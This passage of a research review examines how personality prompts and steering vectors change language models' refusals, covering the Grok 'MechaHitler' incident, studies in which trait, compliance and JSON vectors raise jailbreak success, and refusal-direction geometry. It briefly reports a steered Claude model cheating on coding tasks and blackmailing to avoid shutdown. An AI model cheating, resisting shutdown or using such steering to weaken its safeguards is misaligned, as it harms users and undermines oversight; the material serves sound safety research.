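| Llama-3.1-8B | Minimal | 80.6% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Extremely warm | 80.3% | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy first | 79.9% | 79.9% | 58.6% |

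Warmth made GPT-4o-mini safer and barely affected its accuracy, while in Llama it reduced accuracy and barely affected safety. Shi and colleagues suggest that a caring prompt makes GPT-4o-mini give more weight to the user's welfare. But all seven other prompts, including the accuracy-first one, produced safe responses more often than the minimal prompt did. The minimal prompt may have made the model less safe, for instance by discouraging the warnings and explanations that usually come with a refusal. A test with no system prompt would help settle this.

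Llama did worst with a prompt to write like the user's closest friend. Its score fell to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and 42.6% on MedQA, although the prompt was meant to change only its communication style. The same prompt raised its score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer instructions led it to work through problems more carefully. Comparing prompts that differ in length and structure as well as warmth can't isolate the effect of warmth.

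The link between agreeableness and sycophancy is just as uneven. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 275 personas to 13 open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters. Users stated opinions and invited the model to agree. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model.

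Most models nevertheless agreed with users less with a persona than without one. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score, for example, fell from 0.36 to 0.05. An agreeable persona can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one and still less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. The test covered opinions on subjects such as politics and personal choices, so agreeing didn't always mean endorsing something false.

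A prompt can also increase refusals directly. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona, and the share of attacks they refused on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A shorter version achieved about half of that gain. The persona had no effect on two reasoning models that had lost their safety training and refused nothing either way. "Safety Monitor" describes a job more than a personality, so the result mainly shows that asking for caution works in models that have already learned to refuse. Personality prompts may also affect refusals differently from steering, and *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares the two directly.

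### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The best-known case of a personality prompt apparently causing harm in a public product involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to users' posts from its own account on the social network X.

xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, on 6 July the company published a prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that users were soon accusing Grok of a conservative bias. Late the following evening, a code update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, as xAI later explained in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes.

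On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" and published instructions for harming a named person. xAI began deleting the posts and disabled Grok's replies that evening, 16 hours after the code update. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt.

xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, blames three lines in the old instructions. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI says these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

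These lines are mostly about style. None of them instructs the model to write hateful content, but telling it to match the tone of a hateful thread can have that result. Grok's case is more direct evidence than a quiz score that tone and safety are linked, because the harm appeared in what the model wrote to real users.

The Grok incident is weaker evidence about the cause. xAI says it found the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. That is the right kind of test, but xAI's statement doesn't include the results. The timing doesn't show which of the two changes to the instructions was responsible, because they overlapped and xAI removed the new line on the same night it shut down Grok's replies. The company also had an interest in blaming a faulty prompt, which is easier to fix than a faulty model.

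The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. Musk's comments fit that explanation less well. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics with the system prompt, but there was too much "garbage coming in at the foundation model level". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part.

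Most likely, the instructions triggered the behaviour in a model already prone to it, with some users provoking it deliberately. One incident can't show how much each factor contributed, or whether another model with the same instructions would have done anything worse than make rude jokes. To find out, someone would have to replay the same threads with and without each line of the instructions, on Grok and on other models.

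A later problem with Grok shows that similar symptoms can have different causes. Soon after its launch, Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". According to an xAI statement that Willison also quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a meme about the earlier incident.

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked xAI whether it had seen any warning signs in tests before the July update. They also asked about an incident in May, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. If xAI's account of July is right, tests with polite, isolated questions would probably have missed the problem, because it depended on what users had already posted in the thread.

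## Can steering towards a harmless trait weaken refusals?

Steering towards a harmless trait can weaken refusals, at least in small open-weight models. Steering vectors for traits with no obvious connection to safety have made these models answer more harmful requests. Other vectors have made them refuse more, and the effect is hard to predict from a trait's name.

Steering is harder to inspect than prompting because a developer who reads "extremely negligent" in a personality prompt can expect problems, but can't foresee them by reading the numbers in a steering vector.

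### An audit of nine traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built mean-difference vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and sent each model 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple attacks. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were safe.

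On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under simple attacks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others.

In the paper's more alarming opening example, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42% without any attack. An increase that large may not be typical. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, reports results for three vectors, including one for self-awareness, in the same model at strength 1.5. These vectors raised the rate on plain requests by only 5.2 points on average. The follow-up used a different judge, which may explain part of the gap.

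Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models answer harmful requests more often, as one might expect, because both traits could plausibly make a model more compliant. Other results were less intuitive. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse harmful requests more often, and so did steering towards coordination with other AI systems, even though that trait sounds worrying. Steering towards self-awareness weakened refusals, although the trait sounds harmless.

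A vector that strengthens refusals can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced them.

These effects would have been hard to detect from tests of general knowledge. Scores on MMLU and a trivia benchmark mostly changed by less than 5 points. The largest change was a 12.3-point gain on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B with one of the vectors.

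A steering vector's effect can differ from its trait name in larger models too. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter model that could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. Vectors for five different traits all mainly made it act more independently. A developer going by the name would expect the deference vector to make the model ask the user more questions, but with that vector, questions fell from 78% of its tool calls to 16%. The experiment didn't test refusals.

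### The refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of each vector rather than the meaning of the trait. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found a refusal direction in several models by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

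A steering vector for some other trait may point partly along this direction or partly against it. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction:

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

To calculate the top of the fraction, we multiply each number in $v$ by the number in the same position in $r$ and add the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths.

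In the two-dimensional example, the steering vector for extraversion was (1, 0). Suppose the refusal direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is:

$$1 \times (-0.6) + 0 \times 0.8 = -0.6$$

Steering at strength 1.5 therefore moves the activation along the refusal direction by 1.5 × (−0.6) = −0.9. The model becomes both more extraverted and less inclined to refuse.

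This could explain why the same vector does more damage under attack. Suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 0, and an attack also lowers that component. The starting values in this table are invented.

| Harmful request | Refusal component before steering | After steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 1.1 | Still refuses |
| With a simple attack | 0.5 | −0.4 | Answers |

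*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) found a similar pattern in real activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, attacks moved the activations for harmful requests much closer to those for harmless ones, which left less room to steer without doing damage.

### How well the overlap predicts the effect

Li and colleagues calculated how much each vector changed the attack success rate (ASR) per unit of steering strength:

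$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

They then compared the slopes with the vectors' cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Under one of the simple attacks, similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in slope between vectors ($R^2$) in five of the six models. The more a vector pointed away from refusal, the more it raised the attack success rate.

Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, showed no such relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.02. Steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average under that attack, so there was little variation to explain. On plain requests and under the other simple attack, the relation held in all six models, with $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.98. The correlations are strong, but each rests on only nine vectors.

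Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, because the relation became steeper with size, but the evidence for this is weaker. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and their formulas don't normalise the vectors, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same pattern. On plain requests, the relation also didn't become consistently steeper with size in the Qwen models.

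### Removing the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the change in safety, Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the refusal direction:

$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot r)\, r$$

Here $r$ has length 1. In the two-dimensional example, this gives:

$$(1, 0) - (-0.6) \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)$$

The new vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, since 0.64 × (−0.6) + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. Adding it at any strength therefore leaves the refusal component unchanged.

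This correction weakens the intended trait, as with overlapping trait vectors. At the same strength, the new vector moves the model only 64% as far towards extraversion. It also changes the second number, which the original vector did not. Raising the strength from 1.5 to about 2.3 would restore the full movement towards extraversion, but it would also change the second number by about 1.1.

The vector loses less of the trait's effect when the overlap is small, because the share lost is the square of the cosine similarity. It loses 36% at a similarity of −0.6 but only 4% at −0.2.

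In the real models, the repair reduced the average change in attack success rate by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B under one simple attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This suggests the overlap causes part of the effect, but most of it remained after the repair. The averages count rises and falls alike, so they include vectors that had made a model safer. For those vectors, the repair removes some of the benefit.

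Li and Kasneci had more success when they used an algorithm to find the direction to remove. The algorithm searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. Removing it must also keep the trait's effect close to the original and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates for the self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) vectors, averaged over plain requests, simple attacks and adaptive attacks.

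| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the trait's effect on average in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. They also held up against adaptive attacks that the algorithm hadn't trained on. The main side effect was that the models refused slightly more harmless requests that sound dangerous, at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model.

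Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that produces the trait. Their results don't fully establish this. The algorithm rewards refusals even beyond the unsteered model's level, and removing a well-chosen direction can leave a vector that points slightly towards refusal. Qwen2.5-7B ended up safer than it was without steering, so the method may have added a push towards refusal as well as removing the part that harms safety.

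### Why one direction isn't enough

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction does not seem to fully explain its effect on safety. If it did, reversing the vector would reverse the effect. Li and colleagues found roughly this reversal, but in Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering often weakened safety in both directions. Under one simple attack, the success rate rose by 36.7 points at strength 1.5 and by 13.2 points at strength −1.5.

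A larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), contradicts the geometric account more directly. It tested 67 behaviours on three Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and steering towards one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. Vectors that pointed more towards the refusal direction did not increase refusals more, so low similarity to that direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

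Side effects between two traits can differ depending on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Ong and colleagues had a language model rate behaviour in response to ordinary and borderline requests on a four-point scale, whereas Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers to clearly harmful requests. Similarity to the refusal direction might predict unsafe answers better than it predicts those ratings. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method estimates how a vector's effect would spread through the later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour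 in 68% to 78% of cases, which could help a developer decide what to test first.

A vector can also suppress refusals while pointing only slightly against the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) describes a vector for a "compliant" persona that had a similarity of only −0.18 to the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Under this strong steering, the model complied with 42% of the requests, and 56% of its answers were garbled or otherwise degenerate.

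Zhong and Li think the persona blocks a refusal that the model has already computed. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this result is weak evidence because the removal mostly cancels the vector they had added there. A better test, removing it at layer 22, restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer didn't restore refusals, but adding it at later layers partly did.

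Refusal also seems to involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found typical similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. A steering vector made perpendicular to one could therefore still overlap with others. However, steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect: fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests. This helps explain why a single direction can still predict a good deal.

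Recognising harm may be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. The activations could still mark a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal.

Goyal and Daumé tried to stop four small models from rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous. They made the steering vector perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B still gave safe answers to 94% of plain harmful requests, down from 97%, but its share of safe answers under attack fell from 55% to 30%.

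### Steering towards compliance and JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models towards compliance, so that they would refuse fewer harmless requests, and towards answering in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. A company might make either change to improve its product. Both steering vectors came from harmless examples.

The table shows each vector's benefit and its effect on the attack success rate for 400 harmful requests. For compliance steering, the benefit is the change in refusals of harmless requests. For JSON steering, it is the change in valid JSON answers.

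| Model | Vector | Benefit | Plain requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Compliance | Refusals 9% → 6% | 0% → 16.0% | 77.0% → 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | JSON | Valid JSON 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77.0% → 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | Refusals 2% → 0% | 2.0% → 38.5% | 71.0% → 81.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | JSON | Valid JSON 63% → 69% | 2.0% → 20.0% | 71.0% → 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Compliance | Refusals 18% → 1% | 3.3% → 25.5% | 71.0% → 93.5% |
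| Gemma-7B | JSON | Valid JSON 69% → 81% | 3.3% → 15.5% | 71.0% → 90.3% |

Compliance steering did far more harm than good in Llama-3-8B. The model refused two fewer of 100 harmless requests, but it gave unsafe answers to 146 more of the 400 harmful ones.

The compliance result isn't surprising, because that vector targets refusal directly. Xiong and colleagues built it by comparing answers that began with a refusal to answers that began by agreeing, then added it at nine layers. None of the examples taught the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

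The JSON vector provides stronger evidence of a side effect. It came from pairs of requests that differed only in whether they asked for JSON, so the contrast did not involve refusal or harm. Steering with it still raised the attack success rate on plain requests by 11.5 to 18 percentage points.

It is less clear whether the steering or the JSON format weakens refusals. A prompt that asks for JSON might also weaken them, so a company choosing between steering and prompting would need to compare both on the same harmful requests.

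### The importance of the first few words

Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens refusals mainly by changing how answers begin. They divide the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ into two parts, with $k$ standing for the first few tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\leq k} \mid x) \times P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\leq k})$$

The first part covers the opening, and the second covers the rest of the answer given that opening. A model that has begun with "I'm sorry" will probably go on to refuse. An answer in JSON usually opens with a curly bracket, which rarely begins an apology, and the model then tends to complete the JSON.

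To test this, Xiong and colleagues measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities at each position in 125 harmful answers written by another model. For both vectors, the changes were largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a vector for a new format would change the opening most either way. A more direct test would be to start steering only after the first few tokens. If the model then refused as often as it does without steering, the changed opening would be the likely cause of the weakened refusals.

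The two explanations are compatible. A vector that lowers the refusal component could weaken refusals by making the model less likely to open with an apology. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, but they illustrated this with a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

Adding harmful examples to the data for the compliance vector prevented most of the rise in attack success. Xiong and colleagues paired 50 harmless requests with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, attacks using plain harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Under the adaptive attack, the rates were 73% without steering, 93% with the original vector and 76% with the new one. With the new vector, the model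 refused 1% of harmless requests, which preserved half of the original vector's small reduction in such refusals.

### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with no more than 14 billion parameters. The newest model that Xiong and colleagues tested was GPT-OSS-20B, and they tested it with only the compliance vector and 50 harmful requests. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 6% (three of the 50) on plain requests, and from 62% to 84% under the adaptive attack.

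There is little public evidence about steering in the largest commercial models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that steering a Claude model towards desperation made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve and to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. This shows that steering can change a production model's behaviour as well as its tone, but desperation isn't a harmless trait, and the tests didn't measure refusals.

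Automated judges scored nearly all the answers, and their scores can differ widely. On a separate set of harmful requests, one judge scored 25% of the unsteered Llama-3-8B's answers as refusals, while another scored 86% as refusals. JSON steering reduced refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, according to the first judge, and by 3 to 5 according to the second. Both judges' scores showed a reduction in every model, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

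The steering strengths may be higher than a company would choose, but weaker steering doesn't remove the problem. Under one simple attack on Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci's original vectors raised the attack success rate by 27.3 points at strength 1.5 and by 13.5 points at strength 0.5.

These studies also provide little evidence about personality in the usual sense. Of the nine traits that Li and colleagues tested, only openness belongs to the Big Five. *Persona Non Grata* compared the vectors for all five with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and the conscientiousness vector pointed most strongly away from refusal.

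## Can one personality be safe as a prompt and unsafe as a vector?

In at least one model, it can. *Persona Non Grata* reports an experiment that gave models the same personas by prompting and by steering with vectors. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to be conscientious and agreeable hardly changed how often it gave unsafe answers, but steering it towards the same two traits made it answer most harmful requests. The effect in Llama is large, but most of the other models didn't show it, and its cause is only partly understood.

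### Twenty-five personas and three methods

Ten of the personas set one Big Five trait to high or low and keep the other four moderate. Another ten mostly combine several traits. Four more represent the dark triad, and the last is a neutral baseline with every trait moderate.

The researchers gave each persona to the models in three ways. A system prompt described the character in about 50 words. Few-shot prompting added five harmless sample conversations in character. For steering, they built a mean-difference vector for each trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, normalised it and added it at eight layers with a strength of 1.0. If a persona had several traits, they summed the vectors.

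Each model then received about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, cybersecurity, violence and privacy. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 24 personas, with the neutral prompt for comparison.

| Model | Neutral prompt | System prompt | Few-shot prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
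| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method on Llama, while system prompts were the most dangerous on the other three models.

The prompt results also show whether personality prompts weaken refusals, which Fitz and colleagues didn't test. The prompt for low conscientiousness raised the attack success rate to between 35% and 47% in all four models. The ranking of prompts from most to least dangerous was largely the same across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

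Few-shot prompts were much safer than system prompts on Llama and Gemma, perhaps because the harmless examples encouraged ordinary behaviour. With neutral examples and no persona, the rate on Llama was 2.8%, slightly below the baseline. But this control may have included personas, because the rate was 9.1% in runs labelled "low conscientiousness" and 0.6% in those labelled "high conscientiousness and agreeableness", although both supposedly contained only neutral text.

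### The conscientious cooperator

The paper centres on the "Conscientious Cooperator", a persona whose prompt describes someone "organized, thorough, efficient" and "sympathetic, kind, warm". The table compares it with other personas on Llama.

| Persona | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Conscientious Cooperator | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High openness | 10.5% | 81.0% |
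| Dark triad composite | 31.3% | 66.2% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |

The cooperator was about as safe as the neutral persona when prompted, but it was the most dangerous persona when steered. This reversal appeared in all eight areas. The rate for violent requests rose from 4% with prompting to 100% with steering. The smallest increase was for requests about manipulating people, from 2% to 54%. Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, by contrast, were safer as vectors than as prompts.

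In one example, a user asked how to plagiarise without getting caught. The model declined when prompted to adopt the cooperator persona, but when steered towards it with a vector, it called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list of strategies. With the careless persona, the model gave hesitant tips when prompted but refused when steered.

### Strength and coherence

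A vector might look more dangerous than a prompt just because it is stronger. To check this, the researchers collected 1,400 answers to everyday requests, and another model rated the personality in each on a scale from −2 to 2. They chose the steering strength that came closest to the prompts on average across three personas, which was 1.0, the strength they had already used.

The match was poor for the cooperator, however, whose steered and prompted trait scores differed by 0.41 at strength 1.0, compared with 0.33 at strength 0.75. The paper doesn't report which version was stronger. A modest mismatch is unlikely to explain a rise from 3.7% to 81.8%, but testing this persona at 0.75 would have made the comparison fairer.

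The researchers also tested five personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2. The average attack success rate rose from 11.3% at the weakest setting to 70.2% at the strongest. The cooperator was not safer than the careless persona at any strength, so the reversal doesn't depend on one particular setting.

Another possible explanation is that the safety judge flagged garbled text that contained harmful fragments. This happened with the steered dark triad persona, but the researchers describe the cooperator's unsafe answers at strength 1.0 as coherent and on topic. They give examples but no coherence scores. In a steering test by Zhong and Li on the same Llama model, Llama Guard 3 marked 41.9% of answers unsafe, while another judge's harmfulness score was only 7.0%.

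Three people also labelled 100 of the Llama answers and agreed with one another fairly well. The paper treats this agreement as validation of Llama Guard 3, but it doesn't show that the judge's labels match theirs.

### Five personas behind a correlation of −0.90

*Persona Non Grata* describes the personas' safety rankings on Llama as inverted between prompting and steering, citing a rank correlation of −0.90. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other, with the safest persona under one method being the most dangerous under the other.

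That figure comes from only five personas, at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The paper gives a p-value of 0.037, but this relies on an approximation that works badly for such small samples. Five personas can be ranked in 120 orders, and ten of those give a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

Across all 24 personas at strength 1.0, the correlation on Llama was −0.37, with a p-value of 0.074. There were also fewer than 24 different vectors, because narcissism and Machiavellianism share one set of traits by design. The "Calm Manipulator" and psychopathy personas are defined by different traits, but their steering rates match to a tenth of a percentage point in all four models, so the researchers may have steered both the same way by mistake.

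On Gemma the correlation was +0.24. The paper doesn't report it for the Qwen models, but its published rates give about +0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B and +0.56 for Qwen3.5-27B. The evidence is therefore much stronger for large reversals in particular personas on Llama than for a general inversion of the rankings.

### Do both methods impose the same personality?

A prompt and a vector with the same name can give a model different personalities. The prompts describe every trait they don't target as "average and balanced", but the vectors don't constrain the other traits. On Llama, the conscientiousness vector has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with openness, 0.44 with agreeableness and −0.36 with neuroticism, so adding it probably also makes the model more open, more agreeable and calmer. The strength check couldn't detect this because it compared only the traits each persona was meant to change.

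Prompting and steering also leave the model in different internal states. For three personas on Llama, activations under system prompts had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.92 with those under few-shot prompts, but only 0.51 to 0.54 with those under steering. The researchers appear to have used a steering strength of 4.0 for this comparison, which would exaggerate the difference.

Prompts and vectors can have different effects even when they are based on the same description. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the same descriptions as prompts and as vectors. They measured the effects on the models' questionnaire answers and on their choices in two games of risk. At the standard strength, prompts typically had 11 times as much effect as vectors, and a larger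 share of the prompts' effect was on the choices. Vectors built from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers but affected the choices no more than random vectors did. Some vectors moved choices in the wrong direction, which none of the prompts did.

*Persona Non Grata* compares two ways of requesting a personality, so it doesn't show that one fixed personality is safe as a prompt and unsafe as a vector. A company still faces much the same practical problem, because a control labelled "conscientious" could use either method.

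### A partial explanation from geometry

The paper's explanation is that some trait vectors point away from the refusal direction. Li and colleagues had linked this to unsafe answers for other vectors. The table gives each trait's average similarity to the refusal direction on Llama, and the attack success rate when the researchers steered towards each end of the trait.

| Trait | Similarity to refusal direction | High end | Low end |
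|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The explanation correctly predicts which end of each trait is more dangerous, except for extraversion, whose similarity is close to zero. It also helps explain the cooperator, which combines the two traits that point most strongly away from refusal.

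The refusal direction alone can't explain why steering towards either end of every trait was more dangerous than no steering. The researchers steered towards the low end by reversing the vector for the high end. If only the refusal direction mattered, one of the two should have strengthened refusals, yet all ten rates are above the unsteered 3.8%. For conscientiousness, the two ends average 53%, so steering itself seems to have raised the rate by roughly 50 points, with the direction adding or subtracting about 24.

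Perhaps adding almost any vector of this length disrupts refusals in Llama. Random vectors of the same length would test this, but the paper reports no such control. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) argues that researchers need to compare a vector with random directions before attributing an effect to it.

### How far the result holds beyond Llama

Steering had almost no effect on Gemma. Its rates ranged from 9.5% to 11.7% across all 24 personas, compared with 10.7% for the neutral prompt. Qwen3.5-27B's rates ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, with a neutral rate of 4.3%. The paper suggests that these models have safety mechanisms that resist steering.

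A simpler possibility is that the vectors were too weak, since models differ widely in the strength they need. Banayeeanzade and colleagues needed far higher strengths in a Gemma model than in a Llama one. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a strength of 2 in a Llama model had the same kind of effect as 60 in a Qwen model, though the Qwen model's compressed format had enlarged its activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

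The researchers matched steering strength to the prompts only on Llama, so they may be comparing a strong intervention on Llama with a negligible one on Gemma. Some evidence suggests that the models also respond differently to steering. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) steered models towards refusal and found the largest effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and the smallest in Gemma.

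Qwen3.5-9B did respond to some vectors, despite its low average. The cooperator's rate was 7.5% as a prompt and 23.5% as a vector, a smaller reversal of the same kind. The "Competitive Achiever", which combines high conscientiousness and extraversion with low agreeableness, rose from 10.0% as a prompt to 44.5% as a vector. Single-trait results did little to predict these increases, since steering towards conscientiousness alone produced a rate of 3.5%. Adding calmness to the cooperator's two traits lowered its rate to 1.3%.

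### What reasoning did and didn't prevent

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect harmful requests. The researchers tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, with ten personas and 20 requests from each area.

The reasoning models, DeepSeek and QwQ, were also susceptible to personality prompts. System prompts led to unsafe answers 21.5% of the time in DeepSeek and 23.3% in QwQ, within the range for the four standard models. With few-shot prompts, the rates were 14.3% and 7.3%. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with reasoning switched off, so they can't say how many unsafe answers reasoning prevented.

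The cooperator's reversal appeared again in DeepSeek. With prompting, the cooperator had a rate of 6.3% and the careless persona 21.5%. With steering at strength 4.0, the cooperator reached 60.0%, the highest of any persona, and the careless persona fell to 9.4%. A smaller check at strength 1.0, with 80 answers per persona, gave 51.2% for the cooperator and 33.8% for the careless persona.

The baseline for this replication is puzzling. DeepSeek's rate for the neutral persona under steering was 28.8%, which the paper attributes to the high steering strength. But a neutral persona has no trait to steer towards, so the method as described should leave the model unchanged. If 28.8% is the unsteered rate, steering would have made DeepSeek safer on average, because the other nine personas averaged 21.7%, although the cooperator's vector would still have doubled the rate.

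QwQ showed no clear reversal. Its steering rate was 9.3% overall and 9.4% for the neutral persona, so either the model was robust to the vectors or they were too weak to have much effect.

The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for certain kinds of phrases. DeepSeek wrote longer reasoning than QwQ but was no safer overall under prompting. QwQ more often mentioned rules and abandoned a plan to comply with the request, which might explain why it was safer under steering. Phrase counts can't confirm this, because a model that is going to refuse anyway will tend to mention the rules.

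### Testing the version that will run

A company that has tested a careful, friendly persona as a prompt should test it again before delivering it by steering, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the steering strength. It should test the full combination of traits instead of relying on results for individual traits. Running the same requests without steering, and with a random vector of the same length, would show whether any harm comes from the persona or from steering in general.

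Low rates are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a bank sends its assistant 380 harmful requests and gets 11 unsafe answers, a rate of 2.9%. The standard error is:

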